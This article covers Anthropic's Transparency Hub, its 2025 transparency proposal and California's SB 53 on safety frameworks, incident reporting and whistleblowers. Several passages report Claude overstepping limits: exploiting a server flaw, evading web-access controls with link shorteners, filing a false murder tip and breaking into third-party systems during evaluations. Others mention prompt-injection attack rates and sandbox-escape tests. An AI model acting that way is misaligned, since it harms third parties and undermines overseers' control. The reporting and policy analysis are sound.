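# Anthropic's Transparency Hub and its proposals for frontier AI transparency law

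## The Transparency Hub, the July 2025 proposal and SB 53

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Since February 2025 it has maintained the Transparency Hub, public web pages where it reports on its models, how it enforces its rules for users, and the promises it has made to governments and other bodies. In July 2025 it proposed that the largest AI developers be legally required to publish certain safety documents. In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which included much of what the company had asked for. "Frontier" models are the most capable models at a given time.

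The hub, the proposal and the statute differ greatly in how far they bind Anthropic. When Anthropic discloses something voluntarily, it decides what to report and can stop reporting it. A proposal binds nobody, including the company that makes it. A law in force creates duties that a state can enforce, even if the company no longer supports them. Voluntary commitments, such as those AI companies made on safety at the Seoul summit in 2024, fall between disclosure and legal duty. They are public promises, and a company that breaks one risks its reputation more than a fine. The hub includes voluntary disclosures, such as Anthropic's worldwide count of banned accounts, as well as a page on its commitments and reports required by the European Union's Digital Services Act.

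### Origin and launch

The hub grew out of a page on voluntary commitments that Anthropic published in November 2024. In *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, Swift (2024) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the page detailed 72 promises from the previous 16 months. Anthropic's policy chief told him it could be the start of standard-setting for AI providers.

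Anthropic (2024) lists eight sets of commitments on an archived page marked 19 November 2024. They include the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, two agreements from Seoul, an accord on elections, the Christchurch Call against terrorist content online, and a child-protection pledge from the non-profit Thorn. The page also describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project the company launched in February 2025, so Anthropic must have edited the page after the marked date.

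The wider hub opened on 27 February 2025, according to Plushcap's *February 2025 Summaries* (2025), part of an index of company blog posts. The launch post was about 290 words long. The hub's stated aim was to address the differing documentation requirements of several transparency initiatives and commitments in one structure. C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches Transparency Hub for AI Safety*, a reworded copy of the post, adds that the first report had data on banned accounts, appeals, child-safety reports and government requests. The older commitments page became one of the hub's three main parts, alongside the Model Report and a page on enforcement.

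### The Model Report

Anthropic (2026) summarizes each Claude model in a table on the hub's front page. The table covers the model's release date, the kinds of input and output it handles, its training and training data, and selected safety results. Anthropic also links to the system card, a much longer document on the model's tests and limits.

Anthropic updates this page as it releases models. The version that Anthropic (2025) posted on 3 June leads with the two Claude 4 models, released in May, and the version of 2 October 2026 includes Claude Haiku 5.5, released that month. The page keeps entries for retired models, going back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, though Anthropic sometimes revises them. In June 2025 it described the Claude 4 models' knowledge as reliable up to March 2025, but the current entry gives January.

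Readers can trace some changes in practice because the old entries stay up. Anthropic said it did not train Claude 3.7 Sonnet on any user prompts or outputs. For Claude 4, it listed data from users who had opted in. For Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, it simply lists "user data" among the sources.

Safety results are harder to compare across models, since Anthropic summarises different tests for different ones. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the one for Opus 5.5 covers conversations about disordered eating and attempts to leave a closed test environment. Anyone who wants the same test for every model has to go to the system cards. Some of the results are unflattering. On one benchmark of hidden instructions, which attackers plant in emails or web pages that a model reads, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 7.1%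 for Haiku 5.5, down from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5, but the figure was still 24.4% when Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen.

The table's fields also change. The July 2026 entry for Claude Opus 5 gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the services through which customers can access it, and the computing resources used to develop it. The five newest entries on the October page omit all of these.

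### Enforcement figures

Anthropic updates its System Trust and Reporting page every six months. The 23 July version (Anthropic, 2026) covers January to June 2026 and links to archived copies for earlier half-years. The page includes bans, appeals, and reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It also links to reports on government requests for user data and on threats that the company has investigated.

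The 2025 figures come from two of the archived copies, Anthropic (2025) for the first half of the year and Anthropic (2026) for the second.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans roughly doubled and then rose almost eightfold. The count alone does not show whether misuse surged or enforcement greatly improved. Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts alongside it, so readers cannot calculate a rate, and it does not break the bans down by reason or severity. One person can open many accounts, and the figure excludes misuse that the company fails to detect.

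Anthropic has also widened its description of which bans it counts. In August 2025 it tied bans to violations of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. By January 2026 it also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. It is unclear whether the company had counted such bans before, so the first figure may not be comparable with the other two. The description did not change between the second and third figures, so the jump to 11.4 million must have some other cause.

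The appeals figures are more informative. Overturned bans equalled about 3% of the appeals filed in each half of 2025 and more than 10% in the first half of 2026. The larger number of bans may have caught more innocent users, or reviewers may have become more lenient. The figures don't cover users who never appealed.

The child-safety series has a similar break because its unit changes. Anthropic counted 613 and then 5,005 "pieces of content" in the two halves of 2025, but 15,079 "reports" in early 2026. Over the same period, it added software that detects previously unknown material, alongside its existing matching against known files. None of these numbers measures the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses, such as a model helping with a weapon that kills dozens of people.

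### One text for many commitments

Anthropic (2026) organises its Voluntary Commitments page, last updated on 23 July, by theme, from risk assessment and cybersecurity to societal impact, rather than responding to each set of commitments separately. Anthropic says it does this because the core requirements of these regimes overlap considerably. Most passages end with a line naming the commitments they relate to. The passage on risk assessments, for instance, lists the G7 code, the two Seoul agreements and the newer Trusted Tech Alliance.

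This saves the company work and spares readers much repetition. But a tag shows only that Anthropic considers a passage relevant to a commitment. To find out whether the company has kept that commitment, readers still have to compare its original wording with the text line by line.

Anthropic also keeps half-yearly archives of this page, which began as a list of promises and now includes legal duties. In the copy of 28 August, Anthropic (2025) describes one safety framework, its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The July 2026 page adds the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which the company uses to comply with SB 53 and other regulation.

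Anthropic's report under the G7 Hiroshima process shows how the single text works in practice. The process, named after the 2023 summit in Japan, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD publishes companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about the code. Its web page for Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists the publication date as 15 April, but a PDF copy from Anthropic (2025) is dated 22 April.

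The questionnaire has 39 lettered questions in seven sections. Anthropic refers the reader to the hub in 36 of its answers, and most of those answers contain nothing else. For example, when asked how it defines and classifies risks, the company names the hub's "Risk Identification" section and the menu that contains it. The other three answers are a one-word "yes" on the use of incident reports, a short answer on staff training, and a longer one on how users can tell that they are dealing with an AI.

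Pointing to the hub works well for general questions but less well for exact ones. One question is how often the company reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or sabotage its models. Anthropic points to a hub section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". In the archived copy marked November 2024, with its edits from early 2025, that section lists security controls, outside assessors, threat modelling and supply-chain checks. It gives no interval for reviews and, despite its title, includes no insider-threat programme. By July 2026 Anthropic had renamed the section "Cybersecurity Safeguards" and rewritten it, so anyone who follows the 2025 answer today finds a different text and needs the archive to read the original.

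Anthropic also pointed to the hub when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed it about its whistleblowing policy. It cited the hub's passage on post-deployment monitoring and said it expected to publish more soon.

### The July 2025 proposal

On 7 July 2025, Anthropic proposed legal transparency requirements for every large AI developer. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) presents the plan as an interim step, meant to provide some public accountability while governments, companies and academics worked out agreed safety standards and thorough evaluation methods. Anthropic expected that work to take "months to years". The plan could apply at state, federal or international level.

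The proposal would require developers to publish how they test for dangerous capabilities, but it would not specify which tests they must run or what score is too high. Anthropic argues that evaluation methods go out of date within months, so a law that named specific methods would soon require obsolete ones. It adds that published frameworks and test results would give policymakers evidence on whether stricter rules are necessary. The weakness is that a developer could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. Outsiders could criticise the plan, but the disclosure rule alone would not make the developer improve it.

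The proposal has six tenets:

- The rules should cover only the largest developers of the most capable models.
- Each of these developers should have a safety framework, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework, for assessing and reducing unreasonable risks.
- The developer should publish the framework on its own website, with redactions for sensitive information, and certify that it complies.
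- It should publish a system card when it deploys a model, and update the card if it substantially revises the model.
- Lying about compliance with the framework should be illegal, so that existing whistleblower protections apply.
- Standards should start out light and flexible, and develop as best practice becomes clearer.

Anthropic pointed out that it and other leading developers were already publishing frameworks of this kind. A law would add a common standard. The company wrote that a law would also prevent developers from withdrawing the disclosures, "which are now voluntary," as models become more powerful.

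The hub had been open for four months by then. The idea that Anthropic built it to prepare for such a law is an inference, because neither the hub's own pages nor the accounts of its launch post give that reason, and the July proposal does not mention the hub.

Some circumstantial evidence supports the idea. The copy of the launch post on C# Corner mentions evolving regulation in passing. On 11 February 2025, about two weeks before the launch, Anthropic argued in a statement on the Paris AI summit that governments need to enforce transparency about safety and security plans, according to Plushcap's summary. The hub also fits the proposal's demand for a public website. Against the idea, Anthropic filed the launch under "Societal Impacts" in its news list, but this is weak evidence because it gave the same label to its comments on a Californian report about AI policy. Anthropic's stated reason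 for the hub, the overlap between voluntary regimes, is enough to explain it without any plan for a statute. Much of the hub's content, including the ban counts and the material on elections, also has no counterpart in the July proposal.

### SB 53 from endorsement to entry into force

The step from proposal to law took less than six months:

- In September 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California legislature, Anthropic endorsed the bill and urged the state to pass it.
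- On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.
- In December 2025 Anthropic published the FCF, noting that it had long advocated a federal framework.
- On 1 January 2026 the act came into force, and publishing a safety framework became a legal duty for the large developers it covers.

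## Safety frameworks and system cards as voluntary practice and as legal duty

SB 53 requires much of what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily through its RSP and system cards. It also covers incidents and the risks of models that a developer uses internally, neither of which had duties listed in Anthropic's July 2025 announcement.

The table compares the four main areas. The last column follows the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws.

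| Matter | The hub and linked documents | July 2025 proposal | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Two public frameworks, the RSP and the FCF | Publish a framework and certify compliance | Publish a framework on ten topics and comply with it; review it yearly; justify material changes within 30 days |
| Each model | A summary table and a system card | System card at deployment, updated after substantial revisions | Transparency report at or before deployment |
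| Internal use | Public Risk Reports every three to six months | None listed | Cover it in the framework; send the state confidential summaries |
| Incidents | Separate posts on Anthropic's website, at its discretion | None listed | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic had suggested a lower revenue threshold of around $100 million, with an alternative threshold of about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

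### The ten topics

Under section 22757.12(a), a large developer must describe how it:

1. incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applies safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
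5. uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updates the framework, and decides when a modified model requires new disclosures;
7. protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from tampering or theft;
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. governs itself internally so that it carries out these processes;
10. manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

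A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Anthropic's proposal named the weapons and "misaligned model autonomy" but did not list cyberattacks separately.

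Like the July 2025 proposal, the act sets no minimum level of safety. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. On that reading, a developer could state that it uses no outside evaluators and still comply. But any specific promise a developer makes in its framework becomes a legal duty, which gives developers a reason to be vague.

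Checking compliance is also difficult. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so a change can take effect before the public sees it. The act does not define "material".

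### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

Anthropic published the FCF on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it planned to comply with the act. In its announcement, Anthropic said the FCF covered cyber offence, the four kinds of weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also described a tiered system for evaluating capabilities, along with safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response.

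By July 2026, Anthropic's description of the FCF on the hub also included "harmful manipulation". Either the company had added this risk to the FCF or the first summary was incomplete. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not list manipulation, but the FCF also addresses other regulatory requirements.

Anthropic put the FCF on a portal for compliance documents, in a viewer that made it hard to copy or download and seemed to show the pages as images. One early reader complained about this and got Claude to find the underlying PDF. SB 53 requires "clear and conspicuous" publication on the developer's website but does not specify a file format, so the viewer probably complied. It still made the document harder to search and to compare with later versions.

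Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, says the company keeps the policy separate to keep it focused on the measures Anthropic considers most important, rather than cover every legal obligation. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while SB 53 sets a far lower threshold of 50 casualties.

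The voluntary RSP and the FCF, the compliance document, each cover risks that the other omits. The RSP has a threshold for AI that automates research, a risk missing from Anthropic's list in the FCF. But version 3.0 of the RSP dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. The FCF covers all of these.

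Anthropic may also have a legal motive, though this is an inference. If the RSP were its framework under SB 53, the company could break the law by missing one of the policy's more ambitious promises. Putting those promises in a voluntary document avoids that risk, but also means the state cannot enforce them as framework commitments.

### The February 2026 revision

In July 2025 Anthropic argued that a law would stop developers from withdrawing their disclosures. In December it wrote that SB 53 ensured commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months later, it rewrote the RSP and dropped the policy's best-known commitment.

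Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy linked rising model capabilities to increasingly strict safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. They implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this commitment. It also moved some stronger protections, such as security to stop states from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards, known as ASL-3, whatever its competitors did.

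One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left the actual danger unclear. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest security measures alone. In the policy itself, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

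The revision added a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets non-binding goals, and public Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain its decisions to proceed. Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the revision but came to view it more favourably. They thought it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company would not follow, and noted that the old policy already had an escape clause that applied if competitors did not adopt similar safeguards. But they warned that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that the new documents still relied largely on self-reporting.

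SB 53, on its most natural reading, did not restrict any of this. It requires a large developer to publish "a frontier AI framework" covering the ten topics, and Anthropic has designated the FCF for that purpose. The duties to comply with the framework and to justify changes therefore apply to the FCF, and Anthropic could rewrite the RSP without triggering them.

A court might instead treat the RSP as a framework despite its label, because the act defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the RSP arguably fits that description. Even then, the February revision would probably have satisfied the 30-day rule, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the same day.

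The result would have been much the same if the pause commitment had been in the FCF. Anthropic would have had to obey it while it was in force, but could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification. SB 53 therefore requires a large developer to have a public framework and makes it harder to weaken one quietly, but still allows the developer to weaken it openly. This supports Anthropic's claim about disclosures, but the law gives only limited protection to the commitments they contain.

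Anthropic already keeps a public change log for the RSP on its version page. It explains there, for example, that version 3.1 clarified the company's freedom to pause whenever it saw fit, and that version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The log has not always made changes obvious. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, the next safety level. The version page did not highlight the change, although a linked comparison of the texts discussed it.

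The latest of these updates came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still leaves SB 53's definitions to "separate compliance frameworks".

### What developers must publish about each model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and kinds of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the reporting requirement.

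Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 predates the act, so it shows how much of this the company already did voluntarily. Together with the hub, it compares with the list as follows:

- **Website and contact:** The card gives Anthropic's website, and the hub has an email address for reporting safety issues.
- **Release date and kinds of output:** Both are in the hub's summary table.
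- **Languages and intended uses:** A reader has to look for these in the body of the card, since its abstract is about testing.
- **Restrictions:** Anthropic publishes its Usage Policy separately. The card covers tests of how the models behave when users try to break it.
- **Risk assessments and results:** The card describes a wide range of safety tests before deployment, in line with the RSP. The hub repeats selected results.
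- **Third parties:** The hub names outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR, but its general list does not show who tested which model.
- **Other steps under the framework:** The card refers to the RSP, because the FCF did not yet exist.

SB 53 requires a developer to summarize the assessments it makes under its statutory framework, which for Anthropic is now the FCF. A newer system card that included only the assessments required by the RSP could therefore omit risks that the law covers.

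Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic's proposal also allowed redactions, but the only reasons it gave for redacting system cards were public safety and the safety and security of the model. The exception for trade secrets lets companies withhold more information.

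SB 53's list does not include training data, an area where Anthropic discloses little. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, gives the company a point on only 3 of the first 18 indicators, all on training data. Assessors score each indicator 0 or 1 by comparing a company's documents and answers with a written definition. Anthropic received points for describing how it acquires data, naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out, and notifying users whose data it uses. It received none for the size of its training data, the mix of languages or the sources of licensed data, all of which it called proprietary.

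The scoring gives no partial credit, so a zero can mean partial disclosure or none. For instance, Anthropic got no point for its treatment of data workers because it did not disclose their pay, even though the assessors found significant information on labour protections.

### Risks from internal use

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties. Giving them access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. For internal use, a large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing.

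Developers submit these summaries through a confidential portal, which Cal OES describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The agency must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They may help officials, but outside researchers and the public cannot check them.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are more useful to outsiders. They cover its public models and any internal models that the company decides could pose significant additional risks. At a minimum, these include any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Williams and Freund found the reports' content broadly consistent with what SB 53 calls for in the confidential summaries. Here Anthropic's voluntary practice goes further than the law, although the company decides which other internal models to include. In June 2026, Anthropic called for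 risk reports every six months.

### Incidents

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and thereby demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

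A developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. An earlier California bill would have allowed 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Members of the public can also report incidents. All these reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the agency must produce an annual summary that does not name the developers.

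A disclosure in October 2026 shows how high the threshold is. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction on data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that one case was a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia.

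Based on Anthropic's account, these actions were probably not critical safety incidents. They had "minimal real-world impact", with no reported injuries and nothing close to catastrophic harm, and none of the four behaviours involved access to model weights. Claude's use of link shorteners to evade a control comes closest to the definition. But evading a control does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer, and the act also requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. This reading relies on general descriptions because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details to protect their systems.

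More serious cases may also fall outside the definition. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation, but the evaluation environment had mistakenly been connected to the internet. Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, which makes it harder to argue that Claude deceived its developer. A model might therefore break into another organisation's computers without triggering SB 53's reporting duty.

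Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases and notified the agencies involved. The White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Companies must also report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). California can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, but only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent and aims to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chose this route and failed to meet the federal standard would still violate SB 53.

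## False statements and whistleblower protection

Most evidence that a developer had broken SB 53 would be inside the company or in confidential files at a state agency, so employees may be the only people able to report a violation. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal addressed this only by banning lies about compliance with a safety framework. SB 53 contains a broader ban and also directly protects some employees.

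### The July 2025 argument

Anthropic gave its reasoning in two sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Existing law protects employees who report violations of the law.
2. A developer can act unsafely without violating any law.
3. A ban on lying about compliance with a safety framework would create a violation where a developer hides such conduct.
4. Existing law would therefore protect employees who report those lies.

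California has such a law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains that section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information to certain bodies, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of law. But the proposal was not only for California, and where no such general law exists, the ban would create a violation without protecting the people who reported it.

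Unsafe conduct may well be legal, since even SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, but lying about it may already be illegal under California's unfair competition law, which covers deceptive business practices. The state's Attorney General relied on that law when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, partly over its statements about safety. Anthropic called its rule a "clarification". The rule's main value may be that employees can see at once that they have a violation to report.

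A developer that skips a test promised in its framework and never mentions the test again has broken its word but arguably made no false statement, so a ban on lying may not apply. Anthropic's proposal dealt with this by requiring developers to certify that they comply, so skipping the test would make the certification false. Even then, managers who did not know about the skipped test would be mistaken rather than lying, and Anthropic wanted enforcement to focus on "purposeful misconduct".

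The July proposal would not protect an employee who reports a danger that the developer's framework permits. Suppose a framework does not cover cyberattacks, and an employee finds that a new model could shut down a hospital network. If the company releases the model and truthfully certifies that it followed its framework, the employee has no lie to report, and the proposal protects only reports of lies. SB 53 has a separate provision for such dangers, which Anthropic listed among the bill's main requirements when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

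Vague frameworks are another weakness, because a company that promises only "appropriate" safeguards can hardly break its promise. A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates this problem. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the coding model in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high", the company's first such rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating meant OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against behaviour such as deception and sabotage of safety research, which the company did not appear to have in place.

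OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which this model had not shown. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

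OpenAI's framework was specific enough for outsiders to allege a breach, but its loose wording gave the company a defence. Vague wording weakens whistleblower protection less than it weakens enforcement. An employee who reasonably read the framework as the Midas Project did would have reasonable cause to report a breach, even if a court later agreed with OpenAI.

### SB 53's rule on false statements

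Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the act, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. A statement can mislead without being false, for example if a developer publishes the one dangerous-capability test that raised no concern and leaves out three that did.

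The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere statement is not exempt if the developer had no reasonable basis for it.

SB 53 doesn't need the certification in Anthropic's proposal, because a company that breaks its framework violates the law even if it says nothing about the breach.

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies to false statements, breaches of the framework, missing documents and unreported incidents. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

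A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations, but the act does not specify how to count them. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the act's penalty section does not apply to them.

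### Protection for employees

SB 53 adds a chapter on whistleblowers to the Labor Code. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A developer may not punish them for such a report or use a contract, such as a non-disclosure agreement, to prevent one.

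The chapter protects reports to:

- the Attorney General, including through the state's whistleblower hotline
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 may still protect an employee who reports to the office.

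Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation and response, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

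An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in, say, a dismissal. The developer must then meet a higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The higher standard matters because an employer can usually give another reason, such as poor performance or a reorganisation. Employees who win can recover reasonable legal fees, and courts can order temporary relief while a case continues.

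In December 2025 Anthropic restated its proposal for a federal law and added a ban on punishing employees who raise concerns about violations. This partly fixes the July version's reliance on existing whistleblower law. But the restatement mentions only such concerns, so an employee who reported a danger that broke no rule would still have less protection than under SB 53.

### Four cases

Suppose a risk evaluator at a large developer discovers that the company released a model without running a biological-weapons test promised in its framework. The evaluator is a covered employee and can report the breach to the Attorney General or through the anonymous channel. If the framework didn't require the test, the evaluator could still report a specific and substantial danger. But the danger must meet the act's threshold for catastrophic risk, so a serious risk to ten people would not qualify.

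A product engineer outside the risk teams who learned of the same skipped test would have less protection. SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations of the act under section 1102.5, so the engineer could report the breach, or a false statement that the test had taken place. Anthropic intended its ban on lying to be used this way. But if the company had followed its framework and told the truth, SB 53 would not protect the engineer for reporting that the model was dangerous. The company also would not have to offer the engineer its anonymous channel.

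Some jobs are borderline. A security engineer who guards model weights probably counts as a covered employee, because theft of the weights can lead to a critical safety incident.

The chapter does not cover contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill. If a freelance tester reported the skipped test, the developer could end the contract without violating SB 53's whistleblower provisions. A tester employed by an outside evaluation firm might have rights against that firm under section 1102.5, but probably not against the developer. Contractors can report critical safety incidents to the state as members of the public, but SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation if they do.

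The last case is an honest mistake on the hub. Suppose Anthropic writes that a model cannot give useful help with a chemical weapon, and later discovers that a software error spoiled the test. SB 53 does not require the hub, but its ban on false statements does not mention any particular kind of document, so on a natural reading it also covers voluntary statements, including those on the hub, in blog posts and in interviews. No court appears to have ruled on this.

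Anthropic would probably have a defence if it had run the test carefully and believed the result. The defence would be much weaker if the company had published the claim after staff warned that the test was broken. Leaving the claim online after finding the error would also make good faith harder to argue, although the act has no explicit duty to correct old statements. Many of the hub's figures, such as its counts of banned accounts, fall outside the ban on false statements because they do not concern catastrophic risk.

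The same reading affects the RSP, Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. If the company's only statutory framework is the FCF, its compliance document, then breaking the RSP does not itself violate SB 53. But falsely claiming to have followed the RSP could be a false statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. The law might then protect an employee who reports the claim, though not necessarily one who reports the breach itself.

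### Anthropic's own reporting channels

On the hub, Anthropic describes three ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the RSP. The company says it protects confidentiality so that employees can speak without fear of retaliation.

In December 2025 Anthropic published its policy on reporting RSP violations. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an early assessment by the whistleblower organisation AIWI, calls the policy partial because Anthropic had not published the policies it uses for other misconduct and violations of law. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president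 if they concern that officer.

AIWI welcomed the publication. Of six major AI companies, only OpenAI had already published its policy, in October 2024, after a series of scandals. AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is true in that SB 53 does not require publication, but the act's requirement for an anonymous channel was due to take effect two weeks after Anthropic published. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews, which AIWI described as a first among frontier AI companies.

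AIWI's initial rating covered how much Anthropic had disclosed, not how well the system protects people. AIWI still wanted to know how the policy fitted with Anthropic's unpublished policies, Anthropic's legal basis for describing internal reports of RSP breaches as protected, and how far the policy covered outside partners. Research and evaluation partners seemed able to use the channel, which would go beyond SB 53.

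AIWI cited figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission to explain why internal channels matter. In 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021, the person had first reported internally, but so had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. These percentages describe different groups, so they do not measure the risk of retaliation. An employer is more likely to retaliate when it knows who complained, which is a good reason to want an anonymous channel that works.

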